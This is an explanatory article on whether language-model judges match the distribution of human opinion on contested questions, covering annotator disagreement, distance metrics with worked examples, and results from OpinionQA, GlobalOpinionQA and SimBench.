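# Do language-model judges reproduce the spread of human opinion on contested questions?

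## Language-model judges and human disagreement

A language-model judge is a language model that rates, classifies or compares texts in place of a human annotator. A developer prompts the model with the texts and some criteria, then uses the score, category or winner it returns as they would a person's rating. Judges appeal to developers because they can do this at large scale. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), a study of what training data a fixed budget buys, one judge produced more than three million votes on each of two tasks, which no panel of people could do at a comparable price.

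The choice of rater matters little when nearly everyone would give the same rating. But if people disagree, a language-model judge can pick the most common human answer every time and still misrepresent how divided they are.

### From verdict to preference label

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists three forms of judging: pointwise (score one text), pairwise (choose the better of two) and listwise (order several). The pairwise prompt in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) is typical. Google's Gemini 3 Flash receives a user's request and two responses, weighs them on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and sometimes creativity, and must name A or B as the winner, with no option for a tie. It must also judge from the perspective of "the user", in the singular, which is an odd instruction if users want different things.

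The judge's output becomes a preference label, a record of which of two responses is better, used to train a model. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), the judge scores each response separately from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and the dataset then stores a preferred and a dispreferred response. In *Human or Synthetic?*, the judge, Qwen-3-32B, votes 32 times on each pair, with the order of the two responses shuffled. The dataset stores the majority winner as "chosen" and the other response as "rejected", so a 17 to 15 vote leaves the same record as a 32 to 0 vote. A soft label instead keeps the shares, such as 60% for A and 40% for B. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) contrasts it with the "hard" label, which names a single class.

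Developers commonly use preference labels to fit a reward model, a second model that scores responses, and then train the chatbot towards responses that score highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as the standard sequence once a model can follow instructions. Training on AI feedback uses the same procedure, but the labels come from a model instead of people. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) describes two versions. In Constitutional AI, a model compares two samples under a written list of principles, and its labels replace human labels for harmlessness. In the other version, an off-the-shelf model supplies the preferences for the reward model. In both, if the judge misstates a disagreement, the error goes into the training data.

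### Contested questions

A contested question is one that informed people answer differently and that has no answer key. Some rating tasks do have an answer key. For example, an annotator who marks a response as accurate when it says water boils at 50 °C at sea level has made a mistake.

This line of research began with opinion surveys, which are full of contested questions. By 2023 chatbots were offering opinions when users asked for them (DeepMind's Sparrow, for one, answered that the death penalty should not exist), and some researchers were already trying out language models as simulated survey respondents. Nobody could say in advance whose opinions a model would reflect, because the people who wrote the internet text it learns from, the crowdworkers who rate its answers, and its designers all influence it. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues,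 2023) investigated this by putting questions from American opinion polls to the models, in a test set called OpinionQA. Unlike ordinary benchmarks, the polls came with answers from thousands of people to the same multiple-choice questions.

One survey question is how much the ease of obtaining guns legally contributes to gun violence. Respondents can choose one of four ordered answers, from "A great deal" to "Not at all", or refuse to answer. The survey provides a human distribution, which is the share of people in a stated population who choose each answer. A model's answer to this question cannot be correct in the way its answer to a sum can, but its answers can be closer to or further from that distribution.

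People can disagree about which of two chatbot replies is better. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) gives an example from MultiPref, a dataset in which several people compare the same pairs of replies. A user asks whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One reply says no, and the other says the relationship between embodiment and sentience is an open question. Two annotators chose opposite replies, perhaps because one wanted a straight answer and the other distrusted a straight answer to that question.

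People can also disagree about which of two replies is better when the topic itself is uncontested. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who has overheard the phrase "Schrödinger's cat" and wants it explained. One reply brings in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics and the other is simpler. Annotators disagreed about which was better, and the answer depends on the reader rather than on the physics.

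### Why people disagree

Disagreement between annotators has at least three sources, and they call for different treatment.

The most obvious cause of disagreement among annotators is error. They misread instructions, click the wrong button, get tired, or rush because they are paid per item. They also contradict themselves. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time.

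Ambiguous wording is another source of disagreement. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank reproduce an item in which 100 people judged whether the statement that advances in electronics come in waves follows from the statement that technological advances generally do. Of these people, 82 decided that it follows, 17 that it neither follows nor conflicts, and one that it conflicts. Their answers depended on how they read the relation between "electronics" and "technological advances". Requests to chatbots are often more loosely worded. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", two replies both did so, but in one the chatbot described itself as a robust and scalable database, while the other displayed a command prompt.

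People also disagree because their values and tastes differ, however carefully a question is worded. People who fully understand the gun question still answer it differently. In MultiPref, annotators disagreed over two replies to a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one that rejected the premise and one that began a list. Annotators also differ in their literary taste and in the length and formatting they prefer, though less is at stake.

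Only error is noise in the strict sense, meaning variation that carries no information about the population. The usual remedy for noise is a majority vote. If a question has a correct answer and each annotator independently gets it right four times in five, adding annotators makes the majority ever more likely to be correct, and the minority votes can be discarded. On the gun question, adding respondents only gives a more precise estimate of the minority's size, which a majority vote then discards. Ambiguity is an intermediate case. A better-worded question would remove it, but as long as the wording stands, both readings exist among the people whose answers the label is supposed to represent.

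Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the current term for the legitimate part of this disagreement, human label variation, and argued against assuming that every item has one true label. The size of the legitimate part depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues examined disagreements about chatbot replies in MultiPref and a similar dataset, HelpSteer2, and attributed more than 75% of them at least partly to factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt. This figure is rough, because it comes from small hand-coded samples and a single disagreement can have several causes, but it is still evidence against the idea that dissenting annotators are mostly careless.

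The sources of disagreement on any single item are difficult to separate. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats each observed label as the result of both what the annotator believes the right label to be and how consistently the annotator expresses that belief. A split vote alone does not show how much each contributes. *VariErr NLI* (2024) addresses this by asking annotators for reasons. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label they chose, then judged in a second round whether the labels and explanations were valid. If no annotator judges a label's explanation valid, the label was probably a mistake. The method is good but expensive, and most datasets have nothing like it.

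Forced choices can make indifference look like disagreement. Ten annotators who all call two replies equally good agree with one another, but they might split five to five if they have to choose. A dataset that stores only their choices would look the same as one from a group in which five strongly prefer A and five strongly prefer B.

### Verdicts and estimates

A developer can ask a model which answer to a contested question is better, or what share of people would choose each answer. The first request is for the model's own verdict, and the second is for an estimate of other people's verdicts. The model's role is roughly that of a voter in the first case and a pollster in the second. Voting for the losing candidate is not a factual mistake, but a pollster who predicts that the winner will get 95% of the vote when she gets 55% has made a large one.

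*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares language models with crowdworkers who estimated how members of a given group would answer survey questions. Meister and colleagues took the idea from research on the "perception gap", the difference between the number of people who hold a view and other people's estimates of that number.

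A request for a model's verdict is easy to confuse with a request for its estimate of human opinion, because a verdict also has a set of probabilities behind it. Before a model writes "A" or "B", it assigns each a probability of being the next token (a word or piece of a word). If this token-probability distribution puts 0.9 on A, the model will answer A in about nine runs out of ten when a developer samples from it directly. The 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of people prefer A, since the prompt didn't mention other people. To get an estimate, the developer asks for percentages and the model writes them out, for instance 25% for A, 20% for B, 45% for C and 10% for D. This stated distribution can be very different from the same model's token probabilities.

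When one judge votes 32 times on the same question, the split among its votes measures how consistent the model is with itself, not how much 32 people would disagree. *Human or Synthetic?* states that high self-consistency does not show that a judge reflects human preferences. Instructing the model to answer as a member of some group does not produce an estimate of how opinion is distributed either, because the model still returns one answer.

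Matching the spread of human opinion matters more for a language-model judge than for a chatbot that talks to one person, because a judge can replace many annotators. No single annotator reproduces that spread, but a hundred annotators with one firm opinion each leave a dataset that shows their disagreement, provided someone keeps the individual labels. If one model replaces all hundred, any remaining spread has to come from that model. Santurkar and colleagues nevertheless present their measurements as probes and warn against treating the match as a target to maximise, since an exact copy of American opinion may be undesirable in many applications.

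### Base models and instruction-tuned models

It matters whether the judge is a base model or an instruction-tuned model. A base model is trained only to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and satisfy raters. Lambert illustrates the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the properties of the year 2009, much as a scraped web page might. The instruction-tuned Tülu 3 405B names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

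Pretraining and preference training favor the same answer to a factual question and differ only in how the answer is phrased, but their objectives diverge on contested questions. Internet text comes from people who disagree, so predicting it well tends to require spreading probability over the things different writers would say next. Preference training rewards the response that raters like better and does not require the model to keep the proportions in which people hold their views. This is a reason to expect a difference in spread between base and instruction-tuned models, but not proof of one, so studies such as *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compare both versions of the same models. In practice, the judges that produce labels are nearly always instruction-tuned, because a base model may continue the text of the prompt instead of answering A or B.

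### Three ways to fail

Suppose 60% of a population prefers reply A and 40% prefers reply B. A judge meant to stand in for these people can go wrong in three ways.

A language-model judge can favour an answer other than the one people give most often. Ordinary accuracy checks detect this error because they compare the judge's choice with the majority's.

A language-model judge can identify the most common answer but understate how much people disagree. If 60% of people choose A and the judge puts 97% on A, it gets full marks for accuracy, as would a judge that put 60% on A. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the first judge has shrunk a 40% minority to 3%.

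A judge can also have the right spread for the wrong population. A judge at 60 to 40 may accurately model American adults when the labels are supposed to represent users in Jakarta, or nurses, or people over 65. Measured against the intended population, this error may look like either of the other two, but making the judge less confident across the board will not fix it, because the same numbers would be correct for a different population. *Whose Gold?* (2026) addresses this problem by scoring judges against separate pools of annotators to see whether the choice of pool changes the answer.

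Pooling people's ratings can hide differences in how groups disagree. Occhipinti and colleagues give the example of a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness on a five-point scale. Two men chose the second point and two chose the third. Two women chose the lowest point, one the middle and one the highest. Both groups have the same average, but a judge that exactly reproduced the combined ratings of all eight people would match neither group's spread. Four people per group are too few to support conclusions about men and women in general, but for groups of any size, the pooled ratings will match neither group if the two groups' ratings are distributed differently. A judge can therefore be accurate only about the disagreement of a particular set of people, and researchers have to specify which set.

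## Building the human reference and scoring a model against it

### The population

To score a judge, a researcher needs a human distribution for each item and a measure of how far the judge's distribution is from it. The first step is to choose the population, though the choice of dataset often determines it. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of human answers into one test of how well models predict groups' answers. Its default reference pools everyone who answered a question, so the population is whoever the original researchers recruited, such as American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. For narrower populations, it includes only respondents who share one attribute, such as an age band. Only five of the datasets, all large surveys, had enough respondents for this. It does not combine attributes (women aged 30 to 49,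 say) because such small groups would give noisy distributions.

Screening annotators also changes the population. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. For most items, the annotator reads a context and decides whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The researchers wanted to exclude careless workers, but they could not judge quality by agreement between workers because they were trying to measure disagreement. They therefore tested workers on items where more than 95% of 50 people had given the same answer. About 40% of candidates failed the entry test for this task. One in ten of the later items was a hidden check, and workers whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75% lost access.

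The workers who stayed averaged about 92% on the near-unanimous items. This is good for crowdsourcing, but it means a minority of a few per cent in ChaosNLI could consist entirely of mistakes.

### The number of raters

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) distinguishes matching a specified human distribution from finding an item's one true label. Matching a distribution usually takes more raters.

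In the earlier example, where the population splits 60/40 between replies A and B, a perfect predictor gives exactly those shares. Four raters can only produce shares of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so the predictor's shares will differ from the panel's by at least 10 percentage points. With two options, the total variation distance is the gap between the predicted and observed shares for A. For the perfect predictor, this distance averages about 0.21 across random panels of four raters and about 0.04 across panels of 100. Adding more items doesn't reduce this average distance, because distances are never negative, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

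Small panels also make bad judges look better. A judge that puts 97% on A is 0.37 away from the true distribution. Its average distance from panels of four is about 0.38, so its disadvantage relative to the perfect predictor shrinks from 0.37 to 0.17. With one rater per item, the perfect predictor scores worse than the overconfident judge, with an average distance of 0.48 against 0.41. Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, avoid this reversal. The Brier score sums the squared differences between predicted and observed shares, and its expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true shares, whatever the size of the panel.

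ChaosNLI shows that a small panel's majority label can change when more people rate the same item. For the parts drawn from SNLI and MNLI, two widely used inference datasets, Nie and colleagues selected items on which only three of the five original raters had chosen the winning label. They collected 100 new labels for each item, and the majority label changed on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. One of the items that changed pairs a description of a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones with the statement that she is listening to music. Three of the five original raters said the statement was definitely correct, but 93 of the 100 new raters chose "neither".

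These percentages describe close calls that the researchers picked on purpose. The changed labels make up about 4% and 5% of the full development sets. The number of raters may not explain all of the change, since the new labels also came from different workers under different instructions. If only 7% of people would call the headphones statement correct, three of five raters would do so about three times in a thousand. That is rare for any one item, but the original set had about 10,000 items in which it could happen.

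Even two panels of 100 raters do not always agree on the most common answer. Nie and colleagues collected labels from 100 new raters for 200 items in each part of the dataset. The new panel's majority label matched the first panel's on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items. Comparing two panels in this way gives a realistic ceiling for a judge's score, and it can be done with any dataset large enough to split.

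The number of raters needed depends on what the researcher wants to measure. *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017) sampled labels from a pool of 1,000 crowd workers and found that 15 or 20 per item came close to the whole pool's distribution. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained models on labels from 3 to 100 ChaosNLI raters per item. About ten raters gave most of the possible improvement in how closely the models matched the human distribution. Predicting which items divide people took 20 to 50 raters, because it depends on the share of people who choose each minority label, which a small panel estimates poorly. Kohli expects the pattern, but not the exact numbers, to hold for other tasks.

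A panel large enough for training can still be too small for scoring one item, because training can average out noise across thousands of items. Meister and colleagues calculated that, in their survey data, 30 random draws from a human distribution would differ from that distribution by an average total variation of 0.115. Their own book-preference dataset has about 38 ratings per book (346 people each rated 26 of 235 books), and fewer per group when split by party or sex. A model's measured error on those books therefore includes some error in the reference. This noise falls with the square root of the number of raters, so halving it takes four times as many people.

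### Survey weights

Even a large sample can differ in composition from the population. Survey researchers correct for this with post-stratification weights, which count each respondent more or less heavily so that groups have the same proportions in the sample as in the population. Suppose 70% of respondents have a degree, compared with 40% of the population, and that 51% of graduates and 31% of non-graduates choose answer A. The raw share for A is 45%, and the weighted share is 39%. A judge that matched the raw share would overstate the population's support for A by six points.

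Weighting reduces precision because a few respondents count for many. By the usual approximation (the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights), the 1,000 respondents in this example give about as much information as 700 unweighted ones. Weights also cannot correct for a difference that nobody recorded, such as how often respondents use chatbots.

Hu and colleagues apply weights where they can, as with the European Social Survey. But only eight of their 20 datasets come from representative samples, so the references from the other 12 may describe only the people who took part.

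### Measuring the distance

In a hypothetical example, a question has four ordered answers, A to D. In the population, 45% choose A, 30% B, 15% C and 10% D. A judge's token probabilities are 92%, 6%, 1% and 1%. When asked for percentages, the same model writes 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A uniform guess, which requires no knowledge of people, gives 25% to each answer.

| Measure | Judge's token probabilities | Stated distribution | Uniform guess |
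|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Earth mover's distance | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance (natural logarithms) | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Normalized entropy (humans: 0.89) | 0.24 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| SimBench score | −88 | 80 | 0 |

**Total variation distance** is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions P and Q:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

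The judge differs from people by 47, 24, 14 and 9 points. These add up to 94 points, and half of that gives a total variation of 0.47, which means 47% of the probability would have to move to another answer for the two distributions to match. The judge has the right top answer, yet it is almost twice as far from people as a uniform guess. The same thing happens with real surveys. In the data of Meister and colleagues, a uniform guess has an average total variation of 0.363, while putting all the probability on the true top answer gives about 0.71.

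Total variation ignores the order of the answers. The distance is 0.10 whether a prediction moves ten percentage points of the human distribution from A to B or from A to D. This is right for unordered categories, but on an opinion scale it treats a slight misjudgement like a complete reversal.

**Earth mover's distance** takes order into account. It multiplies the probability that has to move by the number of steps it moves along the scale. With n answers, it is the sum of the gaps between the running totals:

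EMD(P, Q) = Σ |(p₁ + … + pₖ) − (q₁ + … + qₖ)|, for k = 1 to n − 1

The running totals for people are 0.45, 0.75 and 0.90, and for the judge they are 0.92, 0.98 and 0.99. The gaps are 0.47, 0.23 and 0.09, which add up to 0.79. Moving ten percentage points from A to B now counts as 0.10, and moving them from A to D counts as 0.30.

The formula assumes that all steps are the same size, and it has no place for an answer such as "refuse to answer", which researchers have to drop or treat separately. It is also lenient towards overconfidence. Suppose the judge put its 92% on B and 6% on A. Its top answer would no longer be right, and its total variation would rise from 0.47 to 0.62. But its earth mover's distance would fall from 0.79 to 0.71, because B is in the middle of the population's answers and less of the probability has to move far. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) gives a similar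 explanation for the leniency it finds in survey data, which is that token probabilities are usually concentrated on an answer next to the most common human one.

Researchers often report an alignment score, 1 − EMD/(n − 1), where EMD is the earth mover's distance. The score runs from 0 to 1. The judge gets 0.74, which is lower than the 0.80 a uniform guess gets. With only two answers, as in a choice between replies, EMD equals total variation.

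**Jensen-Shannon distance** compares both distributions with their average, M. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is KL(P, Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ):

JS(P, Q) = √(½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M))

The KL divergence alone is very sensitive to small probabilities. If the judge lowered C and D from 1% to 0.1% each and added the difference to A, its divergence from people would rise from 0.80 to 1.36, while its total variation would rise only from 0.47 to 0.49. If the judge gave zero probability to an answer that somebody chose, the divergence would be infinite. The comparison with M prevents this because M is positive wherever either distribution is.

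Jensen-Shannon distance ignores order, as total variation does, and has no simple interpretation as a share of people. Published values also depend on the base of the logarithm. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) uses natural logarithms, which give a maximum of 0.83. With base 2 the maximum is 1, and the judge's 0.38 becomes 0.45. Some researchers leave out the square root and report a divergence, which for this judge would be 0.14 with natural logarithms.

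The Jensen-Shannon results in ChaosNLI resemble the worked example. Nie and colleagues tested text classifiers of the time, such as BERT and RoBERTa, on the MNLI items. The most accurate, RoBERTa-large, chose the new majority label 64% of the time, but its distance from the human distribution was 0.311, slightly farther than a uniform guess at 0.302. Two human panels were about 0.07 apart.

**Normalized entropy** describes the spread of one distribution, and researchers compare the model's value with the human one:

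H(P) = −(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln n

Normalized entropy is 0 if everyone chooses the same answer and 1 if all answers are equally common. The human value here is 0.89 and the judge's is 0.24, so the judge's answers are far too concentrated. Entropy doesn't depend on which answers are the common ones. A model that reversed the human shares, with 10% on A and 45% on D, would match the human entropy but have a total variation of 0.50, worse than the overconfident judge. Average entropy over a dataset can also mislead, since a model could match the human average while being equally unsure about every item. Kohli therefore correlates the model's entropy with the human entropy across items, which tests whether the model is less certain about the items that divide people more.

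A measure that takes the majority label as the truth can favor models that match human opinion less closely. Expected calibration error checks whether a model that gives its answers 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. If "right" means agreeing with the majority, a model that puts 62% on an answer chosen by 62% of people looks underconfident. In Kohli's experiment, models trained on majority labels had a lower calibration error than models trained on the full human distributions (0.036 against 0.098), but their predictions were further from those distributions (a KL divergence of 0.226 against 0.136).

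### Scoring against a uniform guess

A total variation of 0.20 would be good on a question where nearly everyone agrees and poor on one where a uniform guess gets 0.10. The SimBench score puts the distance in relation to that guess:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, uniform))

A perfect match scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. The stated distribution scores 100 × (1 − 0.05/0.25) = 80, and the judge's token probabilities score −88. Ten of the 45 models that Hu and colleagues tested also had negative overall scores.

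This formula gives extreme scores when people are almost evenly divided, and it divides by zero when the split is exactly even. If people split 26/25/25/24, a uniform guess is only 0.01 away, and a prediction with an error of 0.05 scores −400. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the average distance between people and the uniform guess over the whole dataset. This keeps the scores stable, but a question's score then depends on the other questions in its dataset. If the dataset average were 0.40, the judge would score about −18 on the example question instead of −88, and a uniform guess would score about 38. The uniform guess still averages 0 over the dataset, so the published score is best read as a dataset average rather than a score for individual questions.

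Dividing by a baseline doesn't remove noise in the reference. With 100 raters, even a perfect prediction for the example question would have an expected total variation of about 0.06, slightly more than the stated distribution's 0.05. So we can't tell from one question with 100 raters whether the stated distribution is exactly right or slightly off.

### Flat targets

A uniform guess gets an alignment score of 0.80 in the example, where people split 45/30/15/10. The same guess would get 0.94 in a second population that split 30/27/23/20. It uses no information about either population and scores higher in the second only because opinions there are more evenly spread. A model that gives a flat distribution for every question will therefore appear to match the most evenly divided populations best.

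The World Values Survey asks people around the world about their beliefs and values. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their survey answers matched the distributions stated by OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model, when the prompt did not name a country. Mongolia came second, just behind the United States, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text in training.

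The scores for a uniform guess help explain this. The model's alignment with Mongolia was 0.888, and a uniform guess scored 0.863. For the United States, the model scored 0.892 and a uniform guess 0.800. If 0 stands for the uniform guess and 100 for a perfect match, as in SimBench, Mongolia gets about 18, the United States about 46, and Myanmar, near the bottom of the ranking, about 7. Mongolia's high rank is therefore mostly due to how evenly Mongolians divide on these questions. The alignment score is weak evidence that the model's opinions are close to Mongolian ones, though Liu and colleagues do not rule this out.

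Another check is whether the model's top answer matches the most common human answer, and spreading probability evenly across the answers doesn't improve this score. Liu and colleagues use a softer version that gives partial credit for an answer close to the right one on the scale. Both versions ignore spread, and they mean little when opinion is almost evenly split. In one ChaosNLI item, 100 people judged whether a description of a person gliding under a huge parachute implied that the person was "falling to safety". Fifty said it did and 50 said it neither implied nor contradicted this, so there was no single top answer.

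Comparisons between groups need another check, because the groups may have different numbers of raters. Five raters tend to give several different answers, so almost any prediction overlaps with some of them, while a prediction for a single rater either matches that rater's answer or doesn't. A judge can therefore look more faithful to the group with more raters. In a study of judges prompted with demographic profiles, Occhipinti and colleagues corrected for this by keeping one randomly chosen rating per group for each text, recalculating the gaps between groups, and averaging over 20 draws. They kept only one rating because many texts had only one Black or one Asian annotator. After the correction, many of the gaps shrank and some changed sign.

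Matching groups at one rater each makes them comparable for the same judge, but it's a poor way to compare judges, since distances to a single rater favour confident predictions. Instruction-tuned models are much more confident than base models, so Occhipinti and colleagues used accuracy on the top answer as a separate check when comparing judges.

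## Testing models on opinion surveys

### OpinionQA

OpinionQA, which Santurkar and colleagues released in 2023, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls. It compares models' answers with the weighted distributions of answers from American adults as a whole and from each of 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats or people over 65.

The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models and five had further training on human feedback. The researchers gave each model the question with lettered answers and recorded the probability of each letter as the next token. They set the "refused" option aside, rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 1, and calculated the alignment score from the earth mover's distance. The test therefore measured the models' own answers, not their estimates of what Americans think.

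Each of the 60 groups matched the American public better than any model did. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change.

Models resembled different groups depending on their training. Base models' opinions were closest to those of moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's tuned models were closest to liberal, well-educated, wealthy and less religious people. Davinci, an OpenAI base model, had a higher alignment with Americans earning under $30,000 (0.801) than with those earning $100,000 or more (0.777). Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning on human feedback, was closer to the richer group (0.708) than to the poorer one (0.692). OpenAI had described the raters for an earlier model as mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. That fits the pattern in the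 tuned models, but Santurkar and colleagues did not conclude that the raters caused it, because OpenAI had not published who rated its commercial models.

Although text-davinci-003 was closer to liberals than to any other group, it was further than davinci from every ideological and income group, including liberals. Its alignment with liberals was 0.721, against 0.774 for davinci, and its alignment with very conservative people was 0.661, against 0.772.

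The model's lack of spread explains much of this. On most questions text-davinci-003 put more than 0.99 of its probability on one answer, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. No real group is that united, so the model's distribution had to differ from every group's. To check whether the model at least matched a group's most common answers, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each group's distribution until its top answer dominated, then compared the model with the result. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to the sharpened views of liberals and moderates, which suggests that it reproduced their most common answers but not the disagreement within each group.

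Human feedback did not have this effect on every model. AI21's tuned model had an alignment of 0.804 with moderates, almost the same as the 0.810 of j1-grande, one of the company's base models. The base models' higher scores also need some caution, because a uniform guess does well on this measure when opinion is divided. The best score with moderates, 0.822, went to ada, one of OpenAI's small early models. Ada may have earned part of that score by spreading its answers evenly across the options rather than by knowing Americans' opinions.

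### Comparing countries

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic chatbot model trained with human feedback and Constitutional AI. They read its token probabilities and used one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance as the similarity score.

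The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Most of its pretraining text was in English, and most of the human ratings came from North Americans.

Even the countries whose answers were most similar to the model's could differ from it widely on a single question. One survey item asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, but 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it. The model's most likely answer was defensible for the United States, but it gave almost no probability to the answer chosen by a large minority of Americans.

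Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of human-feedback training and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. This is consistent with the loss of spread in text-davinci-003, because a model can become far more certain without changing which country it is closest to. The researchers note that models trained this way tend to spread their probability less evenly than models that are only pretrained.

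Later cross-national studies cover more models and countries. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested eight instruction-tuned models on 144 World Values Survey questions from 66 countries and regions. They asked the models to state the distribution of answers and used the same alignment score as OpinionQA. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.8621. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese developer, was not especially close to China. Its alignment was highest with the United States (0.8972) and Chile (0.8948), and lowest with Egypt (0.7855) and Myanmar (0.7881).

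Flat distributions of opinion raise these scores, so the researchers' other comparison is more informative. They averaged the answers of all the countries and measured how close that average came to each one. DeepSeek-R1 was about as close to the United States as the worldwide average was, and closer than the average was to some other developed countries. For most countries, including Chile and Mongolia, the worldwide average was closer. A developer who knew nothing about Chile would have estimated opinion there better by using the worldwide average than by asking this model without mentioning Chile.

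The two studies seem to disagree about the effect of the prompt's language, but they measured different things. Durmus and colleagues looked at which countries the model's answers were closest to, and these were still Western when the questions were in Russian, Chinese or Turkish. An answer in Russian can move towards Russia while remaining closer to Canada. Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that using a country's language improved alignment in more than 82% of 240 comparisons, some of which also steered the model in other ways. Across their eight models, average alignment with China rose from 0.8124 in English to 0.8365 in Chinese. Durmus and colleagues also had the model translate the questions and then read its token probabilities, whereas Liu and colleagues used the survey's own translations and the percentages the models stated.

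Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. The models generally matched public opinion on broad social issues but consistently misrepresented religious views, especially those of minorities. Prompts in local languages and prompts that named a demographic group reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

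*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested models on an American attitude survey and a values survey from 63 countries. The models reproduced overall distributions reasonably well, but they distorted subgroups in ways the overall score did not show. They also predicted individuals' answers no better than simple methods based on demographic details. A judge that matches the national split may therefore still be wrong about who holds each opinion.

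### SimBench

These studies all used opinion surveys, most with their own questions and scores. SimBench, which Hu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, gave 45 models the same test, drawn from 20 datasets. Besides surveys, the datasets include moral dilemmas, choices between gambles, personality questionnaires, factual questions, ratings of jokes and the ChaosNLI inference items. The respondents come from more than 130 countries. One part of the test has 7,167 cases about broad populations, and another has 6,343 about groups that share one attribute.

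The prompt describes the people who answered, for example as Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. For base models, Hu and colleagues used token probabilities. They used instruction-tuned models as pollsters, in the sense given earlier, asking them to state what percentage of the group would choose each option. They did this because the tuned models' token probabilities did much worse, often far below a uniform guess.

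The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80 out of 100. Its average total variation distance from the human responses was 0.191, compared with 0.348 for the uniform guess. GPT-4.1 scored 34.55 and DeepSeek-R1 34.52. Most models scored below 20, and ten did worse than the uniform guess.

Larger models generally scored higher, and each further gain needed a multiplication of size. Llama 3.1's tuned versions scored −0.15 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), 16.56 with 70 billion and 28.40 with 405 billion. Size also changed the effect of instruction tuning:

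| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.56 | −21.36 |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 13.83 | 9.59 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 15.90 | 18.32 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4.12 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 1.21 | 16.56 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 8.75 | 6.36 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 13.34 | 27.61 |

Tuning lowered the scores of the smaller models in the table and raised those of the largest by as much as 15 points. One possible reason is that writing out sensible percentages is itself difficult for a small model.

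More reasoning made no meaningful difference. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27.77 at low reasoning effort and 28.99 at high effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 40.80 to 39.46 when it was given 4,000 tokens to reason first. When Hu and colleagues told models to think step by step, GPT-4.1 fell from 34.55 to 33.11 and DeepSeek-V3 rose from 32.89 to 33.16. The researchers suggest that deliberating carefully is a poor way to imitate people who answer by quick rules of thumb. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) also found no significant gain from step-by-step reasoning, and the answers clustered heavily on particular options.

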